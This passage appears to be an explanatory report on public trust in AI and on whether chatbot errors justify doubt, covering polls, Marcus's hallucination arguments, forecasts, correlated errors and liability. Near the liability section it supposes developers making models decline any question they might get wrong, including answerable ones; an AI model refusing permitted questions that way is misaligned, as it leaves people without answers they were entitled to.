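Trust varies much more between countries than it has over time in the United States. The public opinion chapter of Stanford HAI's AI Index describes a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. Overall, 58% of employees used AI at work at least semi-regularly in 2025, and 53% trusted it for work. In India, China, Nigeria, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, more than 80% used it regularly and trust was similarly high. In most of Europe and North America, about half used it, and trust was between 40% and 48%.

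The higher trust in countries such as India is probably not due to better answers. Many people there use the same chatbots as Americans and Europeans, and in the audit of BBC news questions described earlier, the chatbots did worse in Hindi than in English. The survey was online, and its Nigerian sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, which probably exaggerates the differences between countries. The researchers report that these differences remain after they adjust for age and education. The survey also counted willingness to share information with AI tools as trust, so it measured more than belief in the answers.

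Ipsos, a polling company, surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries between 21 March and 4 April 2025. The share who thought that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks had risen from 55% to 59% in a year, and the share who said such products made them nervous had risen from 50% to 52%. The set of countries surveyed has changed over time, so small changes in the global average mean little. Only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country surveyed, compared with 81% of Singaporeans.

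### Whether a visible failure moves the polls

If embarrassing mistakes changed public opinion, polls taken before and after them might show a drop in confidence. The table lists four well-publicised failures, each with the closest pair of American polls.

| Failure | Polls before and after | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Google's advice to put glue on pizza, May 2024 | AP-NORC, Oct 2023 and Aug 2024 | Low confidence in AI's information: 61% to 64%, with different wording |
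| Deloitte's refund and the broadcasters' audit of news answers, Oct 2025 | Quinnipiac University, Apr 2025 and Mar 2026 | Trust only some of the time or hardly ever: 75% to 76% |
| Oumi's test of Google's AI Overviews, Apr 2026 | Annenberg Public Policy Center, Feb–Mar and June–July 2026 | Negative view of AI's impact: 42% to 39% |
| Agent incidents disclosed from late July 2026 | AP-NORC, Aug 2024 and Aug 2026 | Low confidence in AI's information: 64% to 49% |

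None of the pairs of polls shows a loss of confidence larger than chance could produce. This is weak evidence that failures have no effect, because the polls are too far apart. If a failure lowered trust for two months, a yearly poll would have only about a one in six chance of falling within that period. With about a thousand respondents in each poll, the drop would also have to be around six points to stand out from chance.

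The effect of the agent incidents on opinion is the hardest to judge. The second Annenberg survey ended on 19 July, shortly before companies began to disclose them. AP-NORC started interviewing on 29 July, when many respondents could not yet have heard the news, and its previous poll was two years old. Confidence might have risen by more than 15 points without the incidents, or they might have made no difference. Gallup's article does not give the dates of its 2026 interviews, so its figures can't show whether the incidents had an effect. The incidents can't have started the wider turn against AI, since Quinnipiac had already recorded most of it by March.

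A better test would be to ask the same people the same question every week, to show any drop after a failure and any recovery. Annenberg interviews such a panel, but only every few months, and has not repeated a question about the accuracy of AI's answers.

### Why trust has lagged behind use

One possible reason is that people who use AI more also encounter more errors. As with invented citations in court filings, the number of errors can rise while the error rate falls if use grows faster. In the Wisconsin survey, seeing a plausible wrong answer was a common experience. But such encounters do not seem to destroy trust among the heaviest users, since NORC found that only 2% of daily users had no trust in AI. The explanation may still apply to people who tried AI and stopped using it.

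Rising expectations could have a similar effect. A user who was delighted in 2023 that a chatbot could write a paragraph may now be angry when it gets one figure wrong in a long report. None of these polls measures how accurate people expect AI to be, so there is no direct evidence for this. Gallup's comparison with human performance gives the idea little support, because disappointment would probably have lowered AI's ratings there too, but they rose.

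Low trust may also be a fair judgement of the tools. When Quinnipiac published its first poll, the computer scientist Brian O'Neill called it "reassuring" that most people trusted AI only some of the time or hardly ever (Quinnipiac University (2025)). Taken literally, those answers are too pessimistic for simple factual questions, since Google's overviews were right about nine times in ten even on Oumi's difficult ones. But people may be thinking about when they can rely on an answer without checking it. In AP-NORC's poll, 42% said it was difficult to verify whether AI-generated information is accurate, and only 20% said it was easy. If people can't tell which answer in ten is wrong, it is sensible for them to trust AI only some of the time on anything important.

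That explains much of the caution about AI's answers, but it can't explain why opinion of AI in general got worse. Confidence in the answers rose or held steady while more people came to expect job losses and social harm, so errors can't be the main reason for the growing hostility. Lower error rates might even increase it, since a more capable system is a more credible threat to jobs.

Some people would be reluctant to rely on AI even if it were proven to make fewer mistakes. Quinnipiac asked people to imagine an AI that was proven to read medical scans more accurately than a doctor. The Decoder reports that 81% would want both to read their scan, 14% only the doctor, and 3% only the AI. O'Neill took this as a sign of distrust. The 81% could equally have reasonably wanted a second reader who might catch what the first one missed, but the 14% chose the reader they had just heard was less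 accurate.

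## Whether mistakes justify doubt about AI

The public is mostly cautious about whether to rely on AI's answers. Some critics go further and argue that the mistakes show limits in language models that developers will never overcome. A person can reject that argument and still have good reasons not to use the systems.

### Marcus's argument that fabrication is unavoidable

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has warned since 2001 that neural networks make things up. One chatbot falsely claimed that he owned a pet chicken called Henrietta. In *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, Marcus examines a short biography of the American actor Harry Shearer from Google's AI Overviews, which called Shearer British and got the name of his character in *This Is Spinal Tap* wrong. Marcus's explanation for the wrong nationality is that words for entertainers often occur near the word "British", so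 a system that predicts likely words may well write "British actor".

In a separate post comparing human and machine errors, Marcus gives the general argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A model produces every statement, true or false, by the same process of working out which words are likely in the context.
2. Nothing in that process compares the statement with the facts.
3. Even a model trained on perfect data would therefore produce some falsehoods.
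4. More data will not supply the missing comparison, so a trustworthy system will probably need a different design.

The third step is largely right for a model that answers from memory, and OpenAI's mathematical bound supports it. The second step is too strong. If nothing in a model distinguished learned answers from guesses, training it to decline more questions would remove right and wrong answers in equal proportion. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered nearly every question. The later GPT-5-thinking-mini declined about half, but it gave almost as many right answers and about two-thirds fewer wrong ones. The two models differ in other ways, but this result is hard to explain unless the newer one has some usable information about which answers it has learned.

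The fourth step depends on whether the system is the language model alone or the model with its tools. Marcus says language models may never check facts reliably "on their own", but most chatbots can now search the web and run code. Adding a search engine doesn't guarantee that the system will use it well, however, as AI Overviews had access to the web when it got Shearer wrong.

### Indifference to truth

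In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Hicks, Humphries and Slater object to the word "hallucination" because it suggests that a model normally perceives the facts and sometimes misperceives them. They prefer "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, which he distinguished from lying because a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, while a liar does and tries to hide it. They argue that language models are indifferent to the truth of their outputs in this sense, because their designers built them to produce text that looks like a statement of fact.

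*Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* replies that Frankfurt's concept applies only to agents, and that a language model isn't one. The Glasgow philosophers partly anticipate this by separating "hard" bullshit, which requires an intention to mislead people about what the speaker is trying to do, from "soft" bullshit, which does not. They hold that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind.

Whichever side is right, indifference to the truth isn't directly connected to the error rate. Frankfurt's definition, which Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit* quotes, allows bullshit to be true. A thermometer is also indifferent to the truth, and people trust it because its readings follow the temperature. A model that was right 99.9% of the time could be as indifferent as one that was right half the time. A lower error rate therefore can't refute the Glasgow argument, and the argument can't show that a particular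 answer is probably wrong. The argument is better as a warning about presentation, because chatbots write like a person who has checked, and readers may trust them as they would trust that person.

### Failing once and being unable

One failure is very weak evidence that a system lacks an ability. A model that fails a kind of task on its only attempt could still have a 90% success rate on such tasks. Ten failures in ten independent attempts would rule out success rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence, and ruling out rates above 5% would take 59 failures in a row. Even then, the result would apply only to one version of the model and one way of asking.

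The kind of mistake a model makes can reveal more than the number of mistakes. Marcus points out that language models broke the rules of chess even though their training text contained the rules and millions of games. A person who understood how a rook moves would hardly ever move it diagonally, so the illegal moves suggest that the models had learned what typical games look like without learning the rules. This is a fair inference about those models. Extending it to later models requires assuming that they learn in the same shallow way, and later evidence has counted against that assumption.

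Robert de Neufville, a professional forecaster, wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he judges that the models are now close. He notes that they understand that probabilities add up to 100% and can count the r's in "strawberry", which earlier models notoriously got wrong. In August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament.

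The strawberry example proves little by itself, because developers can train a model on any failure that becomes famous. The tournament is much better evidence because its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so nobody could have trained a model on the answers. De Neufville works with a company that makes AI forecasters, but the leaderboard doesn't depend on his opinion.

### Proving theorems and misstating facts

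The clearest evidence that AI can make mistakes and still be capable came on 20 November 2026. The mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that day that he and Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library then verified the proof, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Two months before the announcement, Anthropic's leading public model was answering more than a fifth of hard recall questions wrongly.

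A model with a high error rate can still produce a result like this if something filters out the errors. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a valid proof on each attempt, and a checker rejects every invalid one. After 3,000 independent attempts, the chance of at least one valid proof is about 95%. Aaronson observed that no AI result with a Lean certificate had so far needed a retraction, while several results without a certificate had. The models can evidently do mathematics that no person had managed, but they also produce wrong proofs.

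Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, calls the result "truly, genuinely amazing", but emphasises that Alpöge guided the work for months and that it relied on Lean, a proof checker, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have no such checker. He compares the result to Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, which led to little outside chess. In October he made a related complaint about hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI, noting in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) that the company had not disclosed how often its system failed.

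These are good reasons not to assume that an unchecked answer about a tax return is reliable, but they don't justify doubting the ability, and Marcus doesn't use them that way. De Toffoli and Duede make a different objection in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. They argue that a real proof should give people insight and that this one has not. Their objection is about what mathematics is for, and it would apply equally to a system that never made a mistake.

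### How the forecasts turned out

If mistakes signalled a coming plateau, people who took them seriously should have predicted AI progress better than people who did not. The record on this is mixed.

In June 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection, predicted that hallucinations would be "largely eliminated by 2025". Crovitz's *AI gets accurate* recounts that Marcus offered to bet $25,000 against him. Marcus then reported that Suleyman's definition would still allow a model to be wrong 20% of the time. Suleyman was wrong on any ordinary reading of "largely eliminated", but under his own definition the result depends on the test. Google's overviews would pass, since they were wrong on 15% of Oumi's questions in October 2025. In the broadcasters' audit, about 20% of the news answers had major factual errors, which is right at the limit. The leading models would fail on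 hard recall questions, as they got at least 39% of them wrong in November 2025.

Crovitz, co-chief executive of NewsGuard, predicted that models would begin to stop making things up in 2024 because their paying customers insisted on accuracy. His company's later audits don't support this, since chatbots repeated false claims about twice as often in August 2025 as a year earlier.

Sceptics have been more accurate about hallucination than about AI's abilities. O'Brien (2023), in *Tech experts are starting to doubt…*, reported the verdict "This isn't fixable", and models still hallucinate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts about ability and found that superforecasters (people who have forecast world events very well) and the general public had expected far too little progress. AI experts were closer but still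 underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

Todd's examples come mostly from tests and revenue, and other reviews are less one-sided. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the median forecasts for several tests in 2025 were about right, though one was 20 points too low. Progress has been slower than in the scenario *AI 2027*, which describes very rapid progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, first estimated actual progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at about 75%. Four of the five settled forecasts in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) were wrong, all because they predicted too much. The site tracks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than most.

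| Forecast | What happened | Expected |
|---|---|---|
| Suleyman: hallucinations largely eliminated by 2025 | Still common on hard questions | Too much |
| Elon Musk: AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Missed | Too much |
| Sam Altman: AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Missed, according to AI Forecast Ledger | Too much |
| Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics in about 2054 | Solved in 2026 | Too little |
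| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Too little |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 | Too little |

Marcus's forecasting record is mixed. Todd reports that Marcus called Eric Schmidt's July 2025 forecast of major progress in mathematics "pure fantasy", but AI had solved hundreds of open problems by October 2026. Marcus also says he predicted in 2024 that methods that rely on formal checking would help mathematics more than other fields, which seems right. His August 2023 warning that generative AI might be a financial "dud" is harder to judge. In *The great Generative AI unraveling*, Marcus (2026) argues that falling prices and scarce profits support the warning, but admits that high valuations lasted much longer than he expected. Most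 people would not call revenue on the scale shown in the table a dud, though it may never cover the cost.

Language models have continued to make things up since 2023, but anyone who expected their abilities to stagnate as a result was badly wrong. The persistence of errors has been a poor guide to how fast ability grows, at least over these three years.

### The reply that people make mistakes too

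People can refuse to use an AI system without making any claim about its ability. A common reply is that the alternative also makes mistakes. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a version of this argument in May 2025, saying he suspected that models hallucinate less often than people do, though "in more surprising ways". Business Today's *Anthropic CEO says AI hallucinates less than humans now* (2025) reports the remark and mentions that Anthropic's lawyers had recently apologised for a false citation that Claude had put into one of the company's court filings.

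Amodei was right to ask for a comparison, but his general claim can't settle whether to use AI for a particular task. A person deciding whether to use a chatbot for a contract needs to know how it compares with the available lawyer on contracts, not how AI compares with people in general. The second half of his sentence also seriously qualifies the claim.

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (2025), security expert Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that AI mistakes differ from human ones more in their weirdness than in their frequency or severity. People usually make mistakes at the edge of what they know. Their mistakes come in clusters, get worse when they are tired, and often come with an admission of ignorance. A language model, they write, may be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to propose that cabbages eat goats, and will sound equally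 confident about both.

This matters because institutions have designed their checks around human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers in case they lose concentration, and surgeons mark the correct limb before they operate. A check aimed at the places where people usually go wrong may miss most of a machine's errors. Suppose an editor has time to check only the most difficult fifth of a long report, and finds every error there. If a human author makes 5 errors, 4 of them in the difficult part, 1 gets through. If an AI system makes only 2 errors but is equally likely to make them anywhere in the report, an average of 1.6 get through, so the finished report has more errors even though the system made fewer.

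Checking the whole report would fix the problem in this example. An editor who caught 80% of all errors would leave 1 of the human author's and only 0.4 of the machine's. Schneier and Sanders propose new checks of this sort, such as asking a model the same question several times in different words. They also suggest training models to make more human-like mistakes.

Their description fits newer models less well. METR found that GPT-5 failed consistently on some tasks and succeeded consistently on others, so its errors clustered. OpenAI's analysis likewise predicts that errors will cluster around facts that are rare in the training text. Some models, such as Gemini 4 Argon, now often respond that they don't know. Yet a model's weak areas need not match a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux found that ChatGPT 3.5 did no better on problems people found easy than on harder ones, and recent agents can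 still fail when a user rewords a request. A reviewer can learn where a particular model makes mistakes, but can't infer this from where people make them.

### One fault in many places

A fault in one model can mislead everyone who uses it, while human errors are usually more independent. If 1,000 clinics each interpret one difficult scan a day, and each clinic's doctor has a 1% chance of misreading it, about 10 clinics make an error on a typical day, and rarely more than 20. If the clinics all use the same model instead, and it has a 0.5% chance each day of a fault that affects every clinic, the average falls to 5 errors a day, but on about two days a year all 1,000 clinics misread their scans.

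Relying on the same model also weakens second opinions. Two doctors who each err 5% of the time, independently, will both be wrong in 1 case in 400. If both accept the answer of a model that errs 1% of the time, both will be wrong in 1 case in 100. Each doctor then errs a fifth as often, but both are wrong together four times as often. Consulting models from different companies helps only if the models make different errors, and they may well share some if they were trained on the same web pages.

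Real chatbots are less uniform than this, since they often give different users different answers. Shared faults also have an advantage, because the developer can correct them everywhere at once. Waymo, for example, recalled the software for its fleet after its cars passed stopped school buses in Austin. There is no equivalent way to correct a thousand human drivers. Correlated errors are most worrying where a fault could do great harm before anyone noticed it.

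### Who answers for a mistake

A professional who gives bad advice may lose a licence or have to pay damages, but a model can't be penalised in either way. According to Crovitz, Marcus concludes that if companies can't do better than a 20% error rate, the law should hold them responsible for all their errors. Slater puts the responsibility on users, saying in *Truth, Verification and LLMs* that people who rely heavily on a language model for research or essays are failing in their duty to verify.

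Courts have mostly agreed with Slater about professionals. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* were held responsible for their use of AI, and Air Canada was held responsible for its chatbot, so responsibility has not disappeared in those settings. The gap in responsibility is wider when someone asks a chatbot a private question and acts on the answer, because the user has usually agreed to terms that limit the company's liability.

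Compensation affects how accurate a source has to be. Suppose that good advice is worth 10 to a client and acting on bad advice costs 100. If an adviser's insurance would repay 80, the client loses only 20 and breaks even at an error rate of 33%. With a chatbot that pays no compensation, the break-even rate is 9%. A more accurate model may get below 9%, but its accuracy doesn't change that limit. Insurance only moves the loss to somebody else, so the client's reason for preferring the adviser is not necessarily a reason for society to do so.

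Making developers liable for every error would close the gap. But the easiest way for them to comply would be to have the model decline any question it might get wrong, including many it would have answered correctly.

### Keeping the skill to check

Checking works only if the reviewer can recognise the right answer, and people may lose that ability if they stop doing the work themselves. In the first section's worked example, where the error rate is 10%, using the model and checking its output is worthwhile only if the reviewer catches at least 79% of the errors. If the share of errors the reviewer caught fell from 80% to 70%, a small gain would become a loss, even though the model had not changed.

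There is some evidence that doctors become worse at working without AI after they start using it. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 on four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the tool, doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study compared two periods and did not assign the tool at random, so other changes may have contributed to the drop.

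A lower error rate makes it less harmful for reviewers to lose their skill at catching errors, because there are fewer to catch, but it may also make that skill fade faster. A reviewer who reads 50 outputs a day sees about five errors a day at a 10% error rate, and one every four days at 0.5%. It is hard to stay alert for something so rare. An employer could plant known errors in the work to keep reviewers in practice and measure how many they catch.

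### Mistakes that come from refusing

Rejecting a system because it makes mistakes doesn't reduce error if the alternative makes more. In the study of emergency department discharge notes, physicians omitted one item from more than half of their own notes, far more often than the AI drafts did. On those figures, a hospital that rejected the drafts because they sometimes omit things would send out more notes with omissions. Similarly, the participants who bet on their own forecasts after seeing a model err lost money because their forecasts were less accurate than the model's.

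Errors that come from not using AI are harder to see than errors that come from using it. When a lawyer files an invented citation, a judge may describe it in an order and Charlotin may add it to his database. Nobody keeps a list of the people who missed a deadline because they couldn't afford a lawyer and distrusted a chatbot that would have told them about it. A record that includes only the errors from using AI makes refusing to use it look safer than it is. Doctors who would withhold tuberculosis treatment until the disease was far more probable than the calculated threshold for treatment showed a similar bias.

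The argument for using AI holds only where the system beats the available alternative, counting the errors that checking misses. For someone without access to an expert, the alternative may be a guess or no help at all, and even a fairly inaccurate system can be better than that, though not always. Among complaints filed by people representing themselves, AI-assisted ones were more likely to be dismissed than the rest, although the cases behind them may have been weaker. People can also use AI for some tasks and not others, as most programmers do when they keep it away from live systems.

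### Whether a track record is enough

Philosophers have long disagreed about what entitles a person to believe what someone else says. David Hume held in 1748 that people trust witnesses because experience has shown that their reports usually match the facts. Thomas Reid replied in 1764 that people are entitled to trust others by default, since a child who waited for proof would never learn anything. Reid's argument relies on a natural human tendency to tell the truth. A language model's fluency doesn't come from that tendency, so trust in a chatbot needs to rest on a record of accurate answers, the basis Hume gave for trust in witnesses.

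A good record can justify trust in something even if nobody understands how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained its mechanism in 1971. By the same standard, a user could reasonably believe a chatbot with a good enough record, whether or not Marcus is right that it lacks a model of the world. But the user needs to know about the record. The philosopher Laurence BonJour imagined a man, Norman, who is a perfectly reliable clairvoyant but has no evidence of it, and argued that Norman's beliefs are unreasonable even though they are true. A chatbot user who has never checked an answer is in much the same position.

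The record also has to include questions of the kind being asked. A thermometer tested between 0 and 50 degrees may be useless in an oven. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, writes that scientists decide whether to trust a computer simulation by checking that the program calculates correctly, comparing its results with reality, and estimating how uncertain those results are. For neural networks, by contrast, he says that usable estimates of uncertainty are still at an early stage.

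It is hard to decide which group of questions to use when judging a chatbot's reliability. A parent who asks about the dose of a common painkiller for a six-year-old is asking a medical question, a question about a number, and a question that thousands of web pages answer, and the chatbot may have a different error rate on each group. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing a group the generality problem. It has no neat solution, but the narrowest group with enough tested examples is usually the best guide. If a model answers 300 questions about children's doses of common painkillers without an error, its error rate on them is probably below 1%. The parent learns much less from 300 correct answers to questions of all kinds. Understanding why a model makes mistakes can also help predict where its record will stop applying. For example, the explanation of why models guess at rare facts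 is a reason to expect errors about an obscure drug, even after a perfect record on common ones.

A track record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested, and companies replace the model behind a chatbot every few months. People had good reason to distrust GPT-5.6 Sol's unaided memory, but its successor, GPT-6 Astra, got only about half as many hard recall questions wrong. The old model's record gives little reason to either trust or distrust the new one.
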